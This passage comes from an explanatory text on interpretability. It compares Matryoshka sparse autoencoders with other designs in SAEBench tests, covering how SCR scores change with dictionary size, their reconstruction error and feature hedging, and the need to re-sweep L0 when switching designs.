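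In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs also generally improved at SCR as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while most other designs got worse. Those designs still got worse when the researchers varied how many latents they removed, so the fixed limit of 20 removed latents doesn't explain the decline. The researchers suspect that wide dictionaries split general concepts into narrow pieces, and that nested dictionaries prevent this.

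Matryoshka SAEs have a somewhat higher reconstruction error, and their smallest dictionaries may be prone to feature hedging. Trainers also still have to choose L0. The version in *SAEBench*, which uses BatchTopK, often lost its advantage above an L0 of 200. A trainer who switches designs should repeat the sweep, because the best L0 for a plain BatchTopK SAE may be outside the range where the Matryoshka version helps.
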